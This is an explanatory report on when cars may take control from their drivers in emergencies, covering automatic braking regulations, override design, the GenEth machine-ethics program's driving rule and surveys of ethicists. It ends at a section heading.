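# When a car should take control from its driver: settled and disputed emergency interventions

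## What does it mean for a car to take control from its driver?

Many new cars can work their own brakes, steering or engine in an emergency, without waiting for the driver and sometimes against what the driver is doing. In the simplest case, a driver doing 60 km/h is looking at a shop sign and has not seen that the car ahead has stopped. Sensors at the front of his car measure the distance to the stopped car and how fast the gap is closing, and a computer divides the distance by the speed to get the time left before impact. A warning sounds, and when he does not react, the car brakes.

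The original text of *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), a United Nations technical standard for cars and vans, normally requires the warning to come at least 0.8 seconds before the braking, in which time a car at 60 km/h covers about 13 metres. The system must then demand a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared. The regulation still allows a car that starts from 60 km/h to hit a stationary car at up to 35 km/h. From 40 km/h or less, on a dry road in good light, the car must avoid the collision altogether.

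While a car brakes on its own, the driver does not set its speed. An intervention, in this sense, is anything the car does with its brakes, steering or power that the driver did not command, or that goes against the driver's command.

### From a warning to a car that will not start

A warning does not operate any of the car's controls, so it is not yet an intervention. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, points out that the driver keeps final authority because he decides whether to act on the warning. This is also a weakness, because the driver may have too little time, be distracted, or reasonably misinterpret the warning and therefore disregard it.

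The car can go a step further and resist what the driver is doing. Intelligent speed assistance, for example, detects the speed limit and discourages or prevents the driver from exceeding it. According to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, EU rules let manufacturers choose among warning sounds, warning vibrations, feedback through the accelerator pedal and automatic speed control. One kind of pedal feedback makes the accelerator harder to press as the car passes the limit. A steering wheel can stiffen in the same way when the driver starts to change lanes towards a car in his blind spot. In both cases he can still carry on, but he has to use more force.

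A car can also strengthen an action the driver has already begun, without changing the driver's aim. Drivers in an emergency often hit the brake pedal fast but not hard enough. Brake assist treats a fast press as a sign of a panic stop and supplies the missing pressure. Inagaki describes two other systems as extending the driver's capabilities in this way: anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking, and electronic stability control, which helps keep the car from skidding off course.

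Automatic emergency braking goes beyond that, because the driver in the opening example was not trying to stop, and the car braked for him. Emergency steering, a brief automatic turn of the wheels to avoid a collision or stop a dangerous drift out of the lane, also belongs here when the driver has failed to steer.

Other interventions override the driver's command. The car cuts engine power while the driver is pressing the accelerator, or it cancels his steering towards an occupied lane and sets the angle of the tyres itself. The most extreme interventions prevent him from driving at all. With an alcohol interlock, the driver blows into a tube and the engine will not start if the reading is too high. Unlike a system that brakes two seconds before impact, the interlock acts when no collision is imminent, based on a prediction about the whole journey.

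The largest step on this scale is from acting in the driver's place to acting against him. Inagaki sorts a driver's possible actions at any moment into those the situation requires, those it allows and those it rules out. A driver can therefore go wrong by omission, failing to do what the situation requires, or by commission, doing what it rules out. A car that corrects an omission overrides no decision, because the driver made none. To correct a commission, the car has to classify the driver's chosen action as ruled out and not merely unusual. Inagaki built the scheme for drivers who have misread the road, and it is less informative about a driver who has read the road correctly and likes the risk.

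### Who is driving

Nearly all emergency interventions happen in cars that a human is driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body's standard vocabulary, runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full automation). It excludes automatic emergency braking, stability control and lane keeping assistance from driving automation because they act only for a moment and don't change the driver's role. Even at Levels 1 and 2, where the car holds its speed or lane for long stretches, the human is still the driver, and the chart in SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022) shows that the driver must constantly supervise.

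Much of the research on "taking control" in cars concerns the reverse problem, in which an automated car hands driving back to a human. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) divides this handover into two steps, which together usually take a few seconds. First, the human must immediately notice the car's takeover request and take the wheel and pedals. Then he must carry out whatever manoeuvre the traffic requires. The worry is that a person who has not been driving cannot be ready in time. When a car takes control from its driver, the person has been driving all along, and the worry is whether the computer has good enough grounds to take over.

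In this report, an "intervention" is a car taking control from its driver. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) uses the word for the opposite case, in which a driver briefly takes over from an assistance system to correct it and then hands control back.

### Soft and hard, false and missed

Whether the driver can cancel an intervention matters as much as how far it goes. The terms for this, "hard" and "soft" protection, come from aviation. Young, Stanton and Harris contrast Airbus and Boeing in *Driving automation*. Airbus gave its fly-by-wire airliners hard protection, which prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft or pulling more than 2.5 g, even in an emergency. Boeing chose soft protection for the 777, which lets a pilot exceed a limit by applying more force than normal to the control yoke.

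Inagaki applies the same distinction to cars. The driver can cancel a soft intervention but not a hard one. Driver override means cancelling an intervention, for example by steering or pressing the accelerator.

The same function can be hard or soft. Young and colleagues classed speed assistance as hard because the version they discussed simply restricted the car's speed. *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, from the road safety campaign group the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), explains that European law now requires every permitted type to let the driver override it. In the versions that cut engine power, he does so by pressing the accelerator further down. Automatic emergency braking is soft under the United Nations regulation, because the driver can interrupt it with any "positive action" that indicates he is aware of the emergency, such as flooring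 the accelerator or using the indicator. Anti-lock brakes and stability control have been hard for decades. Young and colleagues think hard designs are appropriate only where the right action does not depend on context, and the right response to a skidding wheel depends on it very little.

Overriding a system also differs from switching it off beforehand, because a driver who overrides has seen a particular situation and disagrees with the car about it. If a car has an off switch for automatic braking, the UN text requires at least two deliberate actions to use the switch, forbids using it above 10 km/h and requires the system to turn back on at the next start.

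An intervention that is soft in law, such as emergency braking, can be close to hard in practice. To override it, a driver would have to watch what the system does, judge it to be wrong, decide to intervene and then do so, all within a few seconds. Inagaki doubts that this is realistic.

Override is worth having because the car can be wrong in two ways. In a false intervention, the car acts when no action was needed, such as braking hard for a shadow or a metal plate in the road. In a missed intervention, it fails to act when action would have prevented harm. Designers cannot simply minimise both, because with a given set of sensors, a system that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer crashes but brake unnecessarily more often.

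Let p be the probability that a crash will follow unless the car brakes, B the harm that braking would then prevent, and C the harm done by braking needlessly. Braking is worth it on average when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). Suppose that a crash is fifty times as bad as a needless stop. Then the car should brake whenever p exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. But when p is only just above that threshold, about fifty in fifty-one interventions are needless. A driver who lives with such a car for a month will look for the off switch, and once the system is off, the car will no longer brake when it should.

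The UN regulation says that false braking should not reach the point where it encourages drivers to switch the system off, and that manufacturers should avoid automatic braking where "the driver would not recognise an impending collision". The second standard depends on how a driver would judge the scene as well as on the physics. Braking for the man looking at the shop sign meets it, because he would have recognised the danger at once if he had looked up.

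### What would show that people agree

An intervention has near-consensus when the remaining dispute is about how well it works, not whether a car may make it. Evidence of near-consensus could include ethicists agreeing about the intervention when researchers ask them, legislators requiring it, manufacturers fitting it for years without complaint, and drivers saying they accept it or leaving it switched on. These kinds of evidence often conflict.

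The EU has required speed assistance on all new cars sold since July 2024, but many drivers may not accept it. When the EU was drafting the detailed rules, ETSC reported a survey by ACEA, the European carmakers' association, which found that drivers would be 90 per cent likely to switch off a system that used sounds. That figure is a forecast rather than a record of what drivers did, and it concerns only the mildest version of the system. ETSC also cited it while arguing for the versions that act on the pedal or the speed. Even so, a law requiring a system is much stronger evidence that legislators thought it worth requiring than that drivers wanted it.

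Drivers' acceptance of systems already installed in cars does not necessarily show that they approve of them. Hardly anyone objects to stability control, which is a hard intervention, but Young and colleagues describe its operation as almost transparent to the driver. People may tolerate it because they have thought about it and approve, or because they have never noticed it.

The law can also lag behind engineering and ethical argument. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to keep the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki concluded in 2011 that a car acting on its own decision was not fully compatible with that rule, but argued for allowing it because human abilities are limited. Emergency braking in Japan at the time served only to soften collisions, not to prevent them. He attributes this to the authorities' concern that drivers would stop watching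 the road if they expected the car to do everything. By 2020 the UN regulation required cars to avoid some collisions entirely.

Ethicists usually judge cases with stipulated facts, such as an unconscious driver or a child in the road. A car has to infer such facts from a camera image in a fraction of a second. Agreement about the stipulated cases is useful, but it doesn't settle whether any real car can detect when they occur.

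So no single kind of evidence settles the matter. It helps to ask whether the objector would still object if the system worked perfectly, with no false interventions and no missed ones. If so, the dispute is about whether the car should be allowed to take control; otherwise, it is about how well the system performs.

By this test, the American dispute over automatic emergency braking is about cost, timing and how well the technology can perform, not about whether a car should brake for its driver. A 2024 federal rule requires the system on all new light vehicles from September 2029, and the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, has challenged it in court. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, quote the group's president, who said that the regulator's decision would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", raise prices and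 do little for safety. The government told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years. The argument at the United Nations is of the same kind. The papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* include a French one from September 2025 on false activation and driver intervention.

Speed limiters draw two kinds of objection, and better sensors can answer only the first, which is about performance. Young and colleagues imagine a driver who is halfway past a slow vehicle when an oncoming car appears. He needs to accelerate, but a hard limiter holds him back, where a system that understood the situation would not. Another driver may believe that his speed on an empty road at night is his own affair, and he would object to a flawless limiter just as much, or perhaps more.

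The test works only if "perfectly" covers just the facts about the road, the car and the driver's condition, such as where the other vehicles are, what the speed limit is, whether the driver is awake and what will happen if nobody brakes. It cannot cover which risks a driver is entitled to take, because that is what disputes about permission are about. If a perfect system were defined as one that always does the right thing, every objection would disappear by definition and no disputes about permission would be left.

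## On which cases do ethicists agree?

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson work in machine ethics, the study of how to give machines principles for telling right from wrong. They asked ethicists when a car should take control from its driver. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that takes verdicts on particular cases and searches for a general rule that fits all of them. They tried it on four kinds of dilemma. In the driving dilemma, a driver is speeding, straying from his lane or about to hit something, and the car can either take over or leave him in control.

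The facts of each case are taken as given, so the verdicts are about whether a car may take control, not how well its sensors work.

### The six driving cases

Anderson and Anderson give every action a whole-number score on five features: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to persons. The score is positive if the action serves the feature, negative if it goes against it, and zero if the feature is not at issue. A score of 2 is stronger than a score of 1.

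In Case 1, an object is in the driver's lane, and he is already steering into another lane, which is clear. If the car takes control, the scores are (1, −1, −1, 0, 0). If it leaves him in control, they are (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Either way the car misses the object and leaves its lane, so taking control would only override the driver. The verdict is that the car should not take control. Subtracting the scores of the worse action from those of the better one gives (0, 0, 2, 0, 0). The program learns from this list of differences, called a tuple.

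The table gives all six cases, with the differences in the same order: collision, lane, autonomy, speed limit, harm to persons.

| Case | Should the car take control? | Better action minus worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver is steering round an object into a clear lane | No | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. The driver keeps going in and out of his lane, with nothing ahead | Yes | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital, and the navigation system has a hospital as its destination | No | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
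| 4. The driver, alone, starts to brake for a bale of hay; he cannot change lanes, and a vehicle close behind will run into him if he brakes suddenly | Yes | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5. The driver is far over the speed limit, with no apparent excuse | Yes | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. A person is in front of the car, the driver cannot change lanes, time is running out and he has not begun to brake | Yes | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

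Automatic emergency braking exists for situations like Case 6. The driver fails to brake, which is an error of omission in Inagaki's terms, and the car brakes for him. Cases 4 and 5 require a bolder intervention, because the car has to undo something the driver is doing. In Case 4, the driver braking for the hay is awake, has seen the obstacle and is doing what most people would do, but he is mistaken about the vehicle behind him. The collision score is −1 if the car takes over and −2 if it does not. Both are negative, so presumably the car would let him hit the hay to avoid a worse collision from behind.

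The verdict on Case 3 depends on the driver's reason for speeding and is based on the assumption that there is a patient in the car. The car's evidence for this is that the driver entered a hospital as the destination, but a nurse late for her shift would have entered the same one.

None of the six drivers knowingly puts his passengers at risk, so the verdicts don't settle what a car should do when a driver endangers his friends to frighten them for fun.

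### How the program turns verdicts into a rule

GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for logical rules that hold for every positive example and no negative one. The tuples in the table are the positive examples, and the program reverses their signs to make the negative ones. If leaving the driver in control is better in Case 1, a rule must not also hold for (0, 0, −2, 0, 0), which is the same case with the actions swapped.

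A rule consists of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for every difference between two actions. One action counts as preferable to the other if the differences reach all the minimums in at least one clause. The program starts with a single clause whose minimums are so low that every pair of actions passes, in either order. It then raises the minimums step by step until the reversed cases fail. If a genuine case also fails, the program adds another clause to cover it.

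With Case 1 alone, the ethicist has named only three features: collision, lane and autonomy. Scores run from −1 to 1, so differences run from −2 to 2, and the starting clause, (−2, −2, −2), sets the minimum difference for each feature at −2. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 is enough to separate Case 1, which passes with an autonomy difference of 2, from its reversal, which fails with −2.

Case 2 breaks this rule because the better action is to override the driver. The program raises the minimum for lane-keeping in the existing clause to −1 to exclude the reversal of Case 2, and adds a clause requiring a lane difference of at least 1 to cover Case 2 itself. A minimum of 0 in the new clause would also admit the reversal of Case 1, which has a lane difference of 0. Case 3 introduces the speed limit and harm to persons, but the rule already fits it. Case 4 requires the ethicist to widen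 the scales for collisions and for harm to run from −2 to 2, and the program needs a third clause.

The ethicist's judgments can also contradict each other, when two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts. The ethicist must then change a verdict, add a feature or widen a scale. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*, an earlier account of the program, gives an example from medicine. A system reminds a patient to take a drug, the patient does not want it, and the system must decide whether to notify someone. If the drug would only make him a little more comfortable, the system should respect his wish. If it would make debilitating symptoms disappear, the system should notify someone. The two cases had identical scores when benefit could only be 1 or −1, so the ethicist gave the larger benefit a 2. This is a sensible way to find out what a verdict depends on, but it also means that the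 scores depend partly on the verdicts, because the ethicist adjusts the scores until the verdicts are consistent.

### Working through the finished rule

From the six driving cases GenEth derived a rule with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them satisfy any one of these:

- **Lane clause:** staying in lane is at least 1.
- **Collision clause:** preventing a collision is at least 1.
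- **Harm clause:** preventing harm to persons is at least 1.
- **Speed clause:** keeping within the speed limit is at least 1, and preventing harm is at least −1.
- **Autonomy clause:** staying in lane, autonomy, keeping within the speed limit and preventing harm are all at least −1.

In Case 1, the differences in favour of leaving the driver in control are (0, 0, 2, 0, 0), where the 2 is for autonomy. Lane, collision, harm and speed are all 0, so the clauses that require a 1 in one of them fail. The autonomy clause passes because no difference is below −1. When the comparison is reversed, autonomy is −2, so every clause fails. Leaving the driver in control is therefore preferable to taking over, and not vice versa.

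In Case 3, the drive to the hospital, the differences are (0, 0, 2, −2, 2), which satisfy the harm clause. Reversing the comparison gives (0, 0, −2, 2, −2). Taking control would improve compliance with the speed limit by 2, which is more than the speed clause requires, but it would worsen the prevention of harm by 2, and the clause's second condition allows a loss of at most 1. The autonomy clause also fails. Without the condition about harm, slowing the car down while the passenger's life was in danger would satisfy the rule.

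The rule works much less well on cases outside its training set. Suppose that one action prevents a minor collision but adds serious harm to a person, and that the two actions are otherwise equal. The differences are (1, 0, 0, 0, −4), which satisfy the collision clause. In the opposite direction they are (−1, 0, 0, 0, 4), which satisfy the harm clause. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, which is at best a tie, and a car following the rule could take either. Few ethicists would consider a minor collision as bad as a serious injury.

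The same happens in an ordinary emergency, when a pedestrian steps out, the next lane is clear, and the driver is not reacting. Steering round the pedestrian prevents harm but leaves the lane and overrides the driver. Compared with driving on, its differences are (0, −2, −2, 0, 2), which satisfy the harm clause. The reverse comparison gives (0, 2, 2, 0, −2), which satisfies the lane clause. Under this rule, staying in lane and hitting the pedestrian is therefore as good as steering round him.

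This happens because the lane, collision and harm clauses each set a minimum for one feature and ignore the rest. The rule settles conflicts like those in the six cases, such as autonomy against lane-keeping or the speed limit against a passenger's life, but it gives no way to weigh lane-keeping, collisions and harm to persons against one another. A smaller gap is that the autonomy clause does not mention collisions. If a driver is about to back into his own gatepost and nobody will be hurt, the rule again produces a tie, this time between respecting his autonomy and preventing the collision.

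An ethicist could fix each of these faults by entering the problem case with a verdict. The program would then have to add, for instance, a harm condition to the collision clause. Anderson and Anderson say that a rule drawn from so few cases does not cover everything an assisted driving system should do, and that more cases would refine it. But if every new kind of conflict needs its own verdict, the rule mostly records what ethicists have already decided and offers little guidance on conflicts they haven't been shown.

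Sometimes the program gives a definite answer that the verdicts do not support. If driving slightly over the speed limit scores −1 and correcting it scores 1, the differences in favour of taking control are (0, 0, −2, 2, 0). The speed clause passes and the reversal fails every clause, so the program's answer is that the car should take over. That answer depends on the autonomy clause's minimum of −1 for the speed limit. A minimum of −3 would fit all six cases equally well and would make mild speeding a tie.

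Anderson and Anderson also want such rules to rank lists of possible actions from best to worst. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later version of GenEth that evaluates actions continuously, using eight features such as honouring commitments and preventing immobility. The driving rule could not rank actions reliably. Suppose taking over scores −1 on autonomy, stiffening the steering wheel scores 0 and doing nothing scores 1, with nothing else at stake. The autonomy clause allows a loss of 1, so taking over is no worse than stiffening the wheel, and stiffening the wheel is no worse than doing nothing. Yet taking over is worse than doing nothing, because the loss is 2, so the three actions cannot be ranked consistently. This matters for real cars, which have many options between a warning and full control.

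In the earlier paper, Anderson and Anderson explain why a rule's answers about new cases can only be provisional. Suppose one action satisfies a single duty and the other violates it, so that the difference is 2. The program will set a minimum of −1, which accepts this case and rejects its reversal, a difference of −2. But that minimum also accepts a difference of 0, where neither action is better, and the program would need a further example to raise the minimum to 1.

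### Did other ethicists agree?

Anderson and Anderson devised an "Ethical Turing Test" to find out whether other ethicists shared the program's judgments. It adapts Alan Turing's proposal to compare a machine's conversation with a human's. Ethicists and the program answer the same questions about dilemmas, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients to take medication, asking patients to reconsider a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered them. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88 per cent) agreed with the program. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

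One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 dilemmas. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent, still far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two actions. The effect on the majorities is greater, because six of them disappear. The 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 dilemmas, and no dilemma had more than two dissenters, so six must have had exactly two. On those six, the four outside ethicists split evenly.

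Anderson and Anderson report that the most contested domain was treatment refusal, where a health care worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the patient's decision. They find the consensus particularly clear in the other three domains, including driving. That fits the idea that people agree more readily about a car and a pedestrian than about a patient's right to refuse treatment. But only eight questions concerned driving, and they drew 40 answers, 32 of them from outsiders.

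The program had learned its rule from six of the eight cases, and such training cases made up 60 per cent of the questions in the whole test. Because the rule was built to fit these cases, they are a poor test of it. They still provide fair evidence about the verdicts, because an outside ethicist who agrees that the car should brake for the pedestrian is agreeing about the case, regardless of how the program reached its answer. The training cases may be the more useful part of the test for finding where ethicists agree.

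Only two driving questions tested the rule on new cases. In one, the driver was slightly over the speed limit. In the other, the driver was alone and started to brake for a bale of hay, with no mention of a vehicle close behind. Neither question involved a choice between two serious dangers, so the test could not have revealed the ties described above.

The questions may also have made agreement look wider than it is, because they allow only two answers, that the car takes control or that it does not. An ethicist who would accept a speed cap only if the driver could cancel it has no way to say so. Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would improve the result, and it probably would. But if the new wording indicated which features mattered, it would also settle part of what the ethicists might have disagreed about.

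The evidence that ethicists agree about the six driving cases is encouraging but limited. It is most convincing where there is an independent reason to expect agreement, as in Case 6, where the driver has no evident wish to hit the pedestrian and would be glad afterwards that the car intervened. The verdict on Case 5 rests on yes answers from at most five people, and those answers don't refute the objection that a driver's speed on an empty road is his own business.

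### Should a machine decide where ethicists disagree?

Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions where there is "genuine disagreement among ethicists" about the right thing to do. They think this would rule out fewer decisions than one might fear, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Where ethicists do disagree, their program can help show why. The ethicists may see different features in the case, see the same features to different degrees, or give those features different weights.

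The principle is appealing because a car maker that builds one side of an unresolved moral dispute into millions of cars imposes that side's answer on people who have good reasons to reject it. When a car has a human driver, the maker can also leave the decision to the driver, whereas a driverless car approaching the same hazard must do something whether or not ethicists agree.

But leaving the decision to the driver is one of the two actions scored in every GenEth case, and it too can harm people. If ethicists disagree over whether a car may hold a driver to the speed limit, the principle leaves him free to speed, which is what one side wanted. It may be right to favour the driver because overriding a person needs more justification than leaving him alone, but that is itself a moral position, and a pedestrian on the same road might not share it. Deferring to the driver is also impossible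 if he is unconscious.

It is also unclear how much disagreement counts as genuine. The test results would bar a machine from deciding 11 of the 28 dilemmas if one dissenter among five is enough, but none of them if only a majority against the program counts. Anderson and Anderson treat a majority on every dilemma as a consensus among these ethicists, which is generous because some majorities were three to two.

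A car could not identify disputed cases by checking whether its rule returns a tie. The rule returns a tie in some cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether to steer round a pedestrian into a clear lane, and a firm answer in some that many people dispute, such as mild speeding. Someone would have to list the disputed cases separately and design the car to recognise them.

The principle is more useful as advice to designers and legislators than as an instruction for a car. It puts the burden of proof on those who want the car to act. They can easily meet that burden in Case 6, because a death is nearly certain otherwise and the driver does not want it either. In Case 5 they have to argue from other people's safety, and a driver who fully understands the facts may still disagree.

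### A rule with a grey area

GenEth needs whole-number scores, which a car's sensors do not supply. Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over control*, objects that learning rules from cases requires yes-or-no features with no missing values, whereas real readings change constantly and may be inexact. Part of this objection does not apply to the 2014 version of GenEth, whose scores come in degrees, but the program does need a score for every feature. Anderson and Anderson leave time and probability to whichever part of the system supplies the scores, although they consider adding probabilities to the clauses in future. As it stands, the rule treats a pedestrian detected with certainty the same as one detected with 2 per cent confidence if both receive the same score.

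Narayanan's alternative uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. It takes the distance to the vehicle in front, the car's speed and its position in its lane, and rates each as low-risk or high-risk to some degree. Speeds up to 40 mph are fully low-risk, speeds of 80 mph or more are fully high-risk, and 60 mph is half low-risk and half high-risk.

Two reasoners then evaluate the same readings. The first classifies taking control as right or wrong, which represents duty. The second classifies it as good or bad, which represents consequences, including the effect on the driver's autonomy. Each reasoner has only two principles. Taking control is wrong (or bad, for the second reasoner) if distance, lane position and speed are all low-risk, and right (or good) if all three are high-risk. A controller combines the results, so the car should take over if doing so is both right and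 good, and should not if it is both wrong and bad.

The output falls on a scale from 1 to 10. An output below 5 means there is no ethical reason for the car to take over, and an output of 6 or more means it should. Outputs between 5 and 6 are classed as grey, meaning the system gives no clear result. In a simulation that ran through many combinations of readings, 227 of 308 samples were below 5, 61 were at 6 or more, and 20 were grey. These shares do not show how often a driver would meet a grey case, because the simulation took more samples when the output was changing quickly.

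The grey class in this design has little to do with disagreement among ethicists, so it is of little use to anyone who wants machines to hold back where ethicists disagree. In fuzzy logic of this kind, a statement that joins several conditions is only as true as the least true of them. A driver who does 60 km/h in the middle of his lane towards a stopped car has a dangerous distance, a safe lane position and a low-risk speed, so neither the principle for all-safe readings nor the principle for all-dangerous readings applies at all. The result is 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, and the case is grey. A driver at 90 mph on an empty road and one who weaves at low speed with nothing ahead are also grey cases. GenEth's ethicists would have the car take over in all three situations, or in cases very like them.

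Narayanan calls the principles minimal and uncontroversial, and they are, because they cover only extreme cases. Almost everyone can agree that a car should take control when it is too close, too fast and leaving its lane all at once, but emergency braking has to act on much less than that. Narayanan chose the thresholds for demonstration and leaves designers to pick suitable ones, so it would be unfair to treat the numbers as a proposal. The structure of the principles is a more serious problem. Because they require the car to be leaving its lane, no choice of thresholds will make a car that is staying in its lane brake for a stopped vehicle.

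Narayanan also claims that the system reduces human bias, because it generates its own data by simulation and learns rules from them. One learning method recovered rules that classified all 308 samples correctly. One of these rules supports taking over when the distance and lane readings are both risky and the speed is above about 66 mph. But the data came from the designer's principles and thresholds, and the learned rules restate them, so more simulation will not reveal whether 66 mph is the wrong speed.

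### How philosophers judge drivers

A larger and more recent body of evidence comes from psychologists and philosophers who study how people judge behaviour in traffic. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Participants rated how morally acceptable a human driver's behaviour was in low-stakes stories, on a scale from 1 to 10. The survey did not cover when a car should take control.

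In one story, a parent driving a child to school is running late when the traffic light turns yellow. The researchers varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether the parent stopped or sped up to beat the light, and whether the child arrived on time or missed school after a minor crash. A second story, about taking a cat to an animal hospital, followed the same pattern. Each philosopher read one version of each story.

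The driver's character, obedience to the rules and the outcome all affected the ratings. Good drivers who obeyed the rules averaged 7.8, and bad drivers who broke them averaged 2.9. Good drivers who broke the rules averaged 4.6, about the same as bad drivers who obeyed them. GenEth has no feature for character, and a driver's motive affects its verdicts only when it changes something else, as when speeding to a hospital prevents harm to a passenger. If philosophers care this much about who is driving and why, the car lacks some of the information they would use to judge a driver.

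Pflanzer and colleagues expected philosophers who judge acts by their consequences to care more about the crash, and those who believe in duties to care more about the traffic light. They found no significant difference of this kind, which they take as a hopeful sign that people with different moral theories could accept the same guidelines for automated cars.

The study found no difference between schools of thought, but this does not mean that individual philosophers agreed, since ratings varied more within the schools than between them. The sorting into schools was also rough, as the largest group, labelled virtue ethicists, scored high on all three theories. The cat story explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in ratings, so the researchers dropped it when they re-tested their hypotheses, and the main results therefore rest on a single incident at a traffic light. The philosophers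 also knew how each journey had ended, information that is not available when a car must decide whether to take control.

A follow-up study makes the agreement look broader but less stable. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) tested 457 professional ethicists with slightly adapted versions of the same stories. About half read the stories, and the rest watched them as computer-generated video clips. Moral theory again made no significant difference. But viewers rated drivers who obeyed the rules higher than those who broke them (4.9 to 3.3), while readers rated the rule-breakers higher (5.2 to 3.8). The researchers have no compelling explanation, but they suggest that readers may have seen running a stop sign as a minor breach of convention compared with the driver's character and the outcome.

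Because the result reverses when the format changes, it is a reason to doubt GenEth's test, whose driving questions were also short verbal descriptions. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the verdict about the pedestrian, where far more is at stake than a traffic rule. Cecchini and colleagues leave open whether ethicists with different theories would still agree when the stakes are high.

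## Why is automatic emergency braking widely accepted?

The ethicists' firmest verdict was that a car should brake for a pedestrian when its driver does not. In March 2016, 20 manufacturers with more than 99 per cent of the American market voluntarily promised to fit low-speed automatic emergency braking, which brakes for vehicles ahead, to nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022. About 90 per cent of the light vehicles built in 2022 had some version of it, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), by the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA made a stricter version compulsory in the same document.

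Automatic emergency braking is widely accepted in large part because it brakes so late and so briefly that it seldom interferes with what the driver is trying to do.

### From the sensors to the brakes

The system uses a camera behind the windscreen, a radar at the front of the car, or both. A camera is better at telling a pedestrian from a lamp post, while a radar measures distance and closing speed directly, day or night. Many times a second, software turns their readings into a list of nearby objects, each with a position and a speed.

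The software then predicts the car's path from its speed and turning rate. A car travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) and turning at 0.1 radians per second follows a circle with a radius of 200 metres. A vehicle parked on the outside of the bend may briefly be straight ahead, but it is not on that circle, so the car should not brake for it.

The computer calculates the time until the car would hit an object in its path. When that time falls below a first threshold, the car warns the driver. Many systems then brake gently, which slows the car a little and gives the driver a jolt that is hard to miss. The last step is full braking. NHTSA also counts brake assist, which strengthens the driver's own braking, as part of automatic emergency braking.

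How long the car can put off full braking depends on its stopping distance. A car with speed v and constant deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed while stopping is v/2, so it travels v²/2a. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the results are these:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time to collision when braking must start |
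|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 0.5 s |
| 60 km/h | 17.4 m | 1.0 s |
| 80 km/h | 30.9 m | 1.4 s |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 1.7 s |

Real brakes also need a moment to build up pressure, and a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 3 metres every tenth of a second. If the vehicle ahead is moving steadily, v is the closing speed, so a car at 100 km/h that comes up behind one at 80 km/h needs less than 2 metres of gap to avoid hitting it.

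Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so automatic braking is more difficult at high speed. At 30 km/h, the car can wait until a crash is half a second away and almost certain. At 100 km/h, it has to decide more than three times as early, when the driver may still be planning to brake or steer away.

### Why the car waits

The car should brake when the probability of a crash, p, exceeds C/(B + C), where B is the harm that braking prevents and C is the harm of braking needlessly. The reason to wait is that p changes from moment to moment.

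Suppose a thousand drivers, each travelling at 60 km/h, are three seconds from hitting a stopped vehicle and have not yet braked. Of these, 998 will brake or change lane in time and two will crash, so p is 0.002. If a crash is again fifty times as bad as a needless stop, this is well below the threshold of about 0.02, and the car should leave the driver alone. By the time 1.1 seconds remain, 996 of the drivers have acted. Of the other four, two are about to act and two have not noticed the stopped vehicle. Now p is 0.5, far above the threshold, so the car should brake.

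The car can still stop at that point, so the delay does no harm. A system that braked at three seconds would prevent two crashes and make 998 false interventions. If each prevented crash counts as 50 and each false intervention as −1, its net score is −898. The system that waits prevents the same two crashes with two false interventions, for a net score of 98. These numbers are made up, but drivers do resolve most such approaches themselves.

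Delaying automatic braking also reduces conflict with the driver. Three seconds from a slow vehicle, a driver may know that it is about to turn off, or may be choosing a gap in the next lane, and braking would interfere. With one second left at 60 km/h, a driver who has not braked or steered probably has no such plan. This argument is weaker at high speed, because a driver can often still steer round an obstacle when it is too late to stop.

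A designer who worries about false interventions can make the car brake even later, so that it still crashes but at a lower speed. If a car travelling at speed v starts braking too late to stop, with distance d left and deceleration a, it hits at √(v² − 2ad). Braking at about 8 m/s² from 60 km/h with 10 metres left reduces the impact speed to 39 km/h and removes more than half of the car's kinetic energy. UN Regulation No. 152 allows this compromise at higher speeds, but the American standard does not, which is the source of most of the manufacturers' complaints about it.

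### The precedent of stability control

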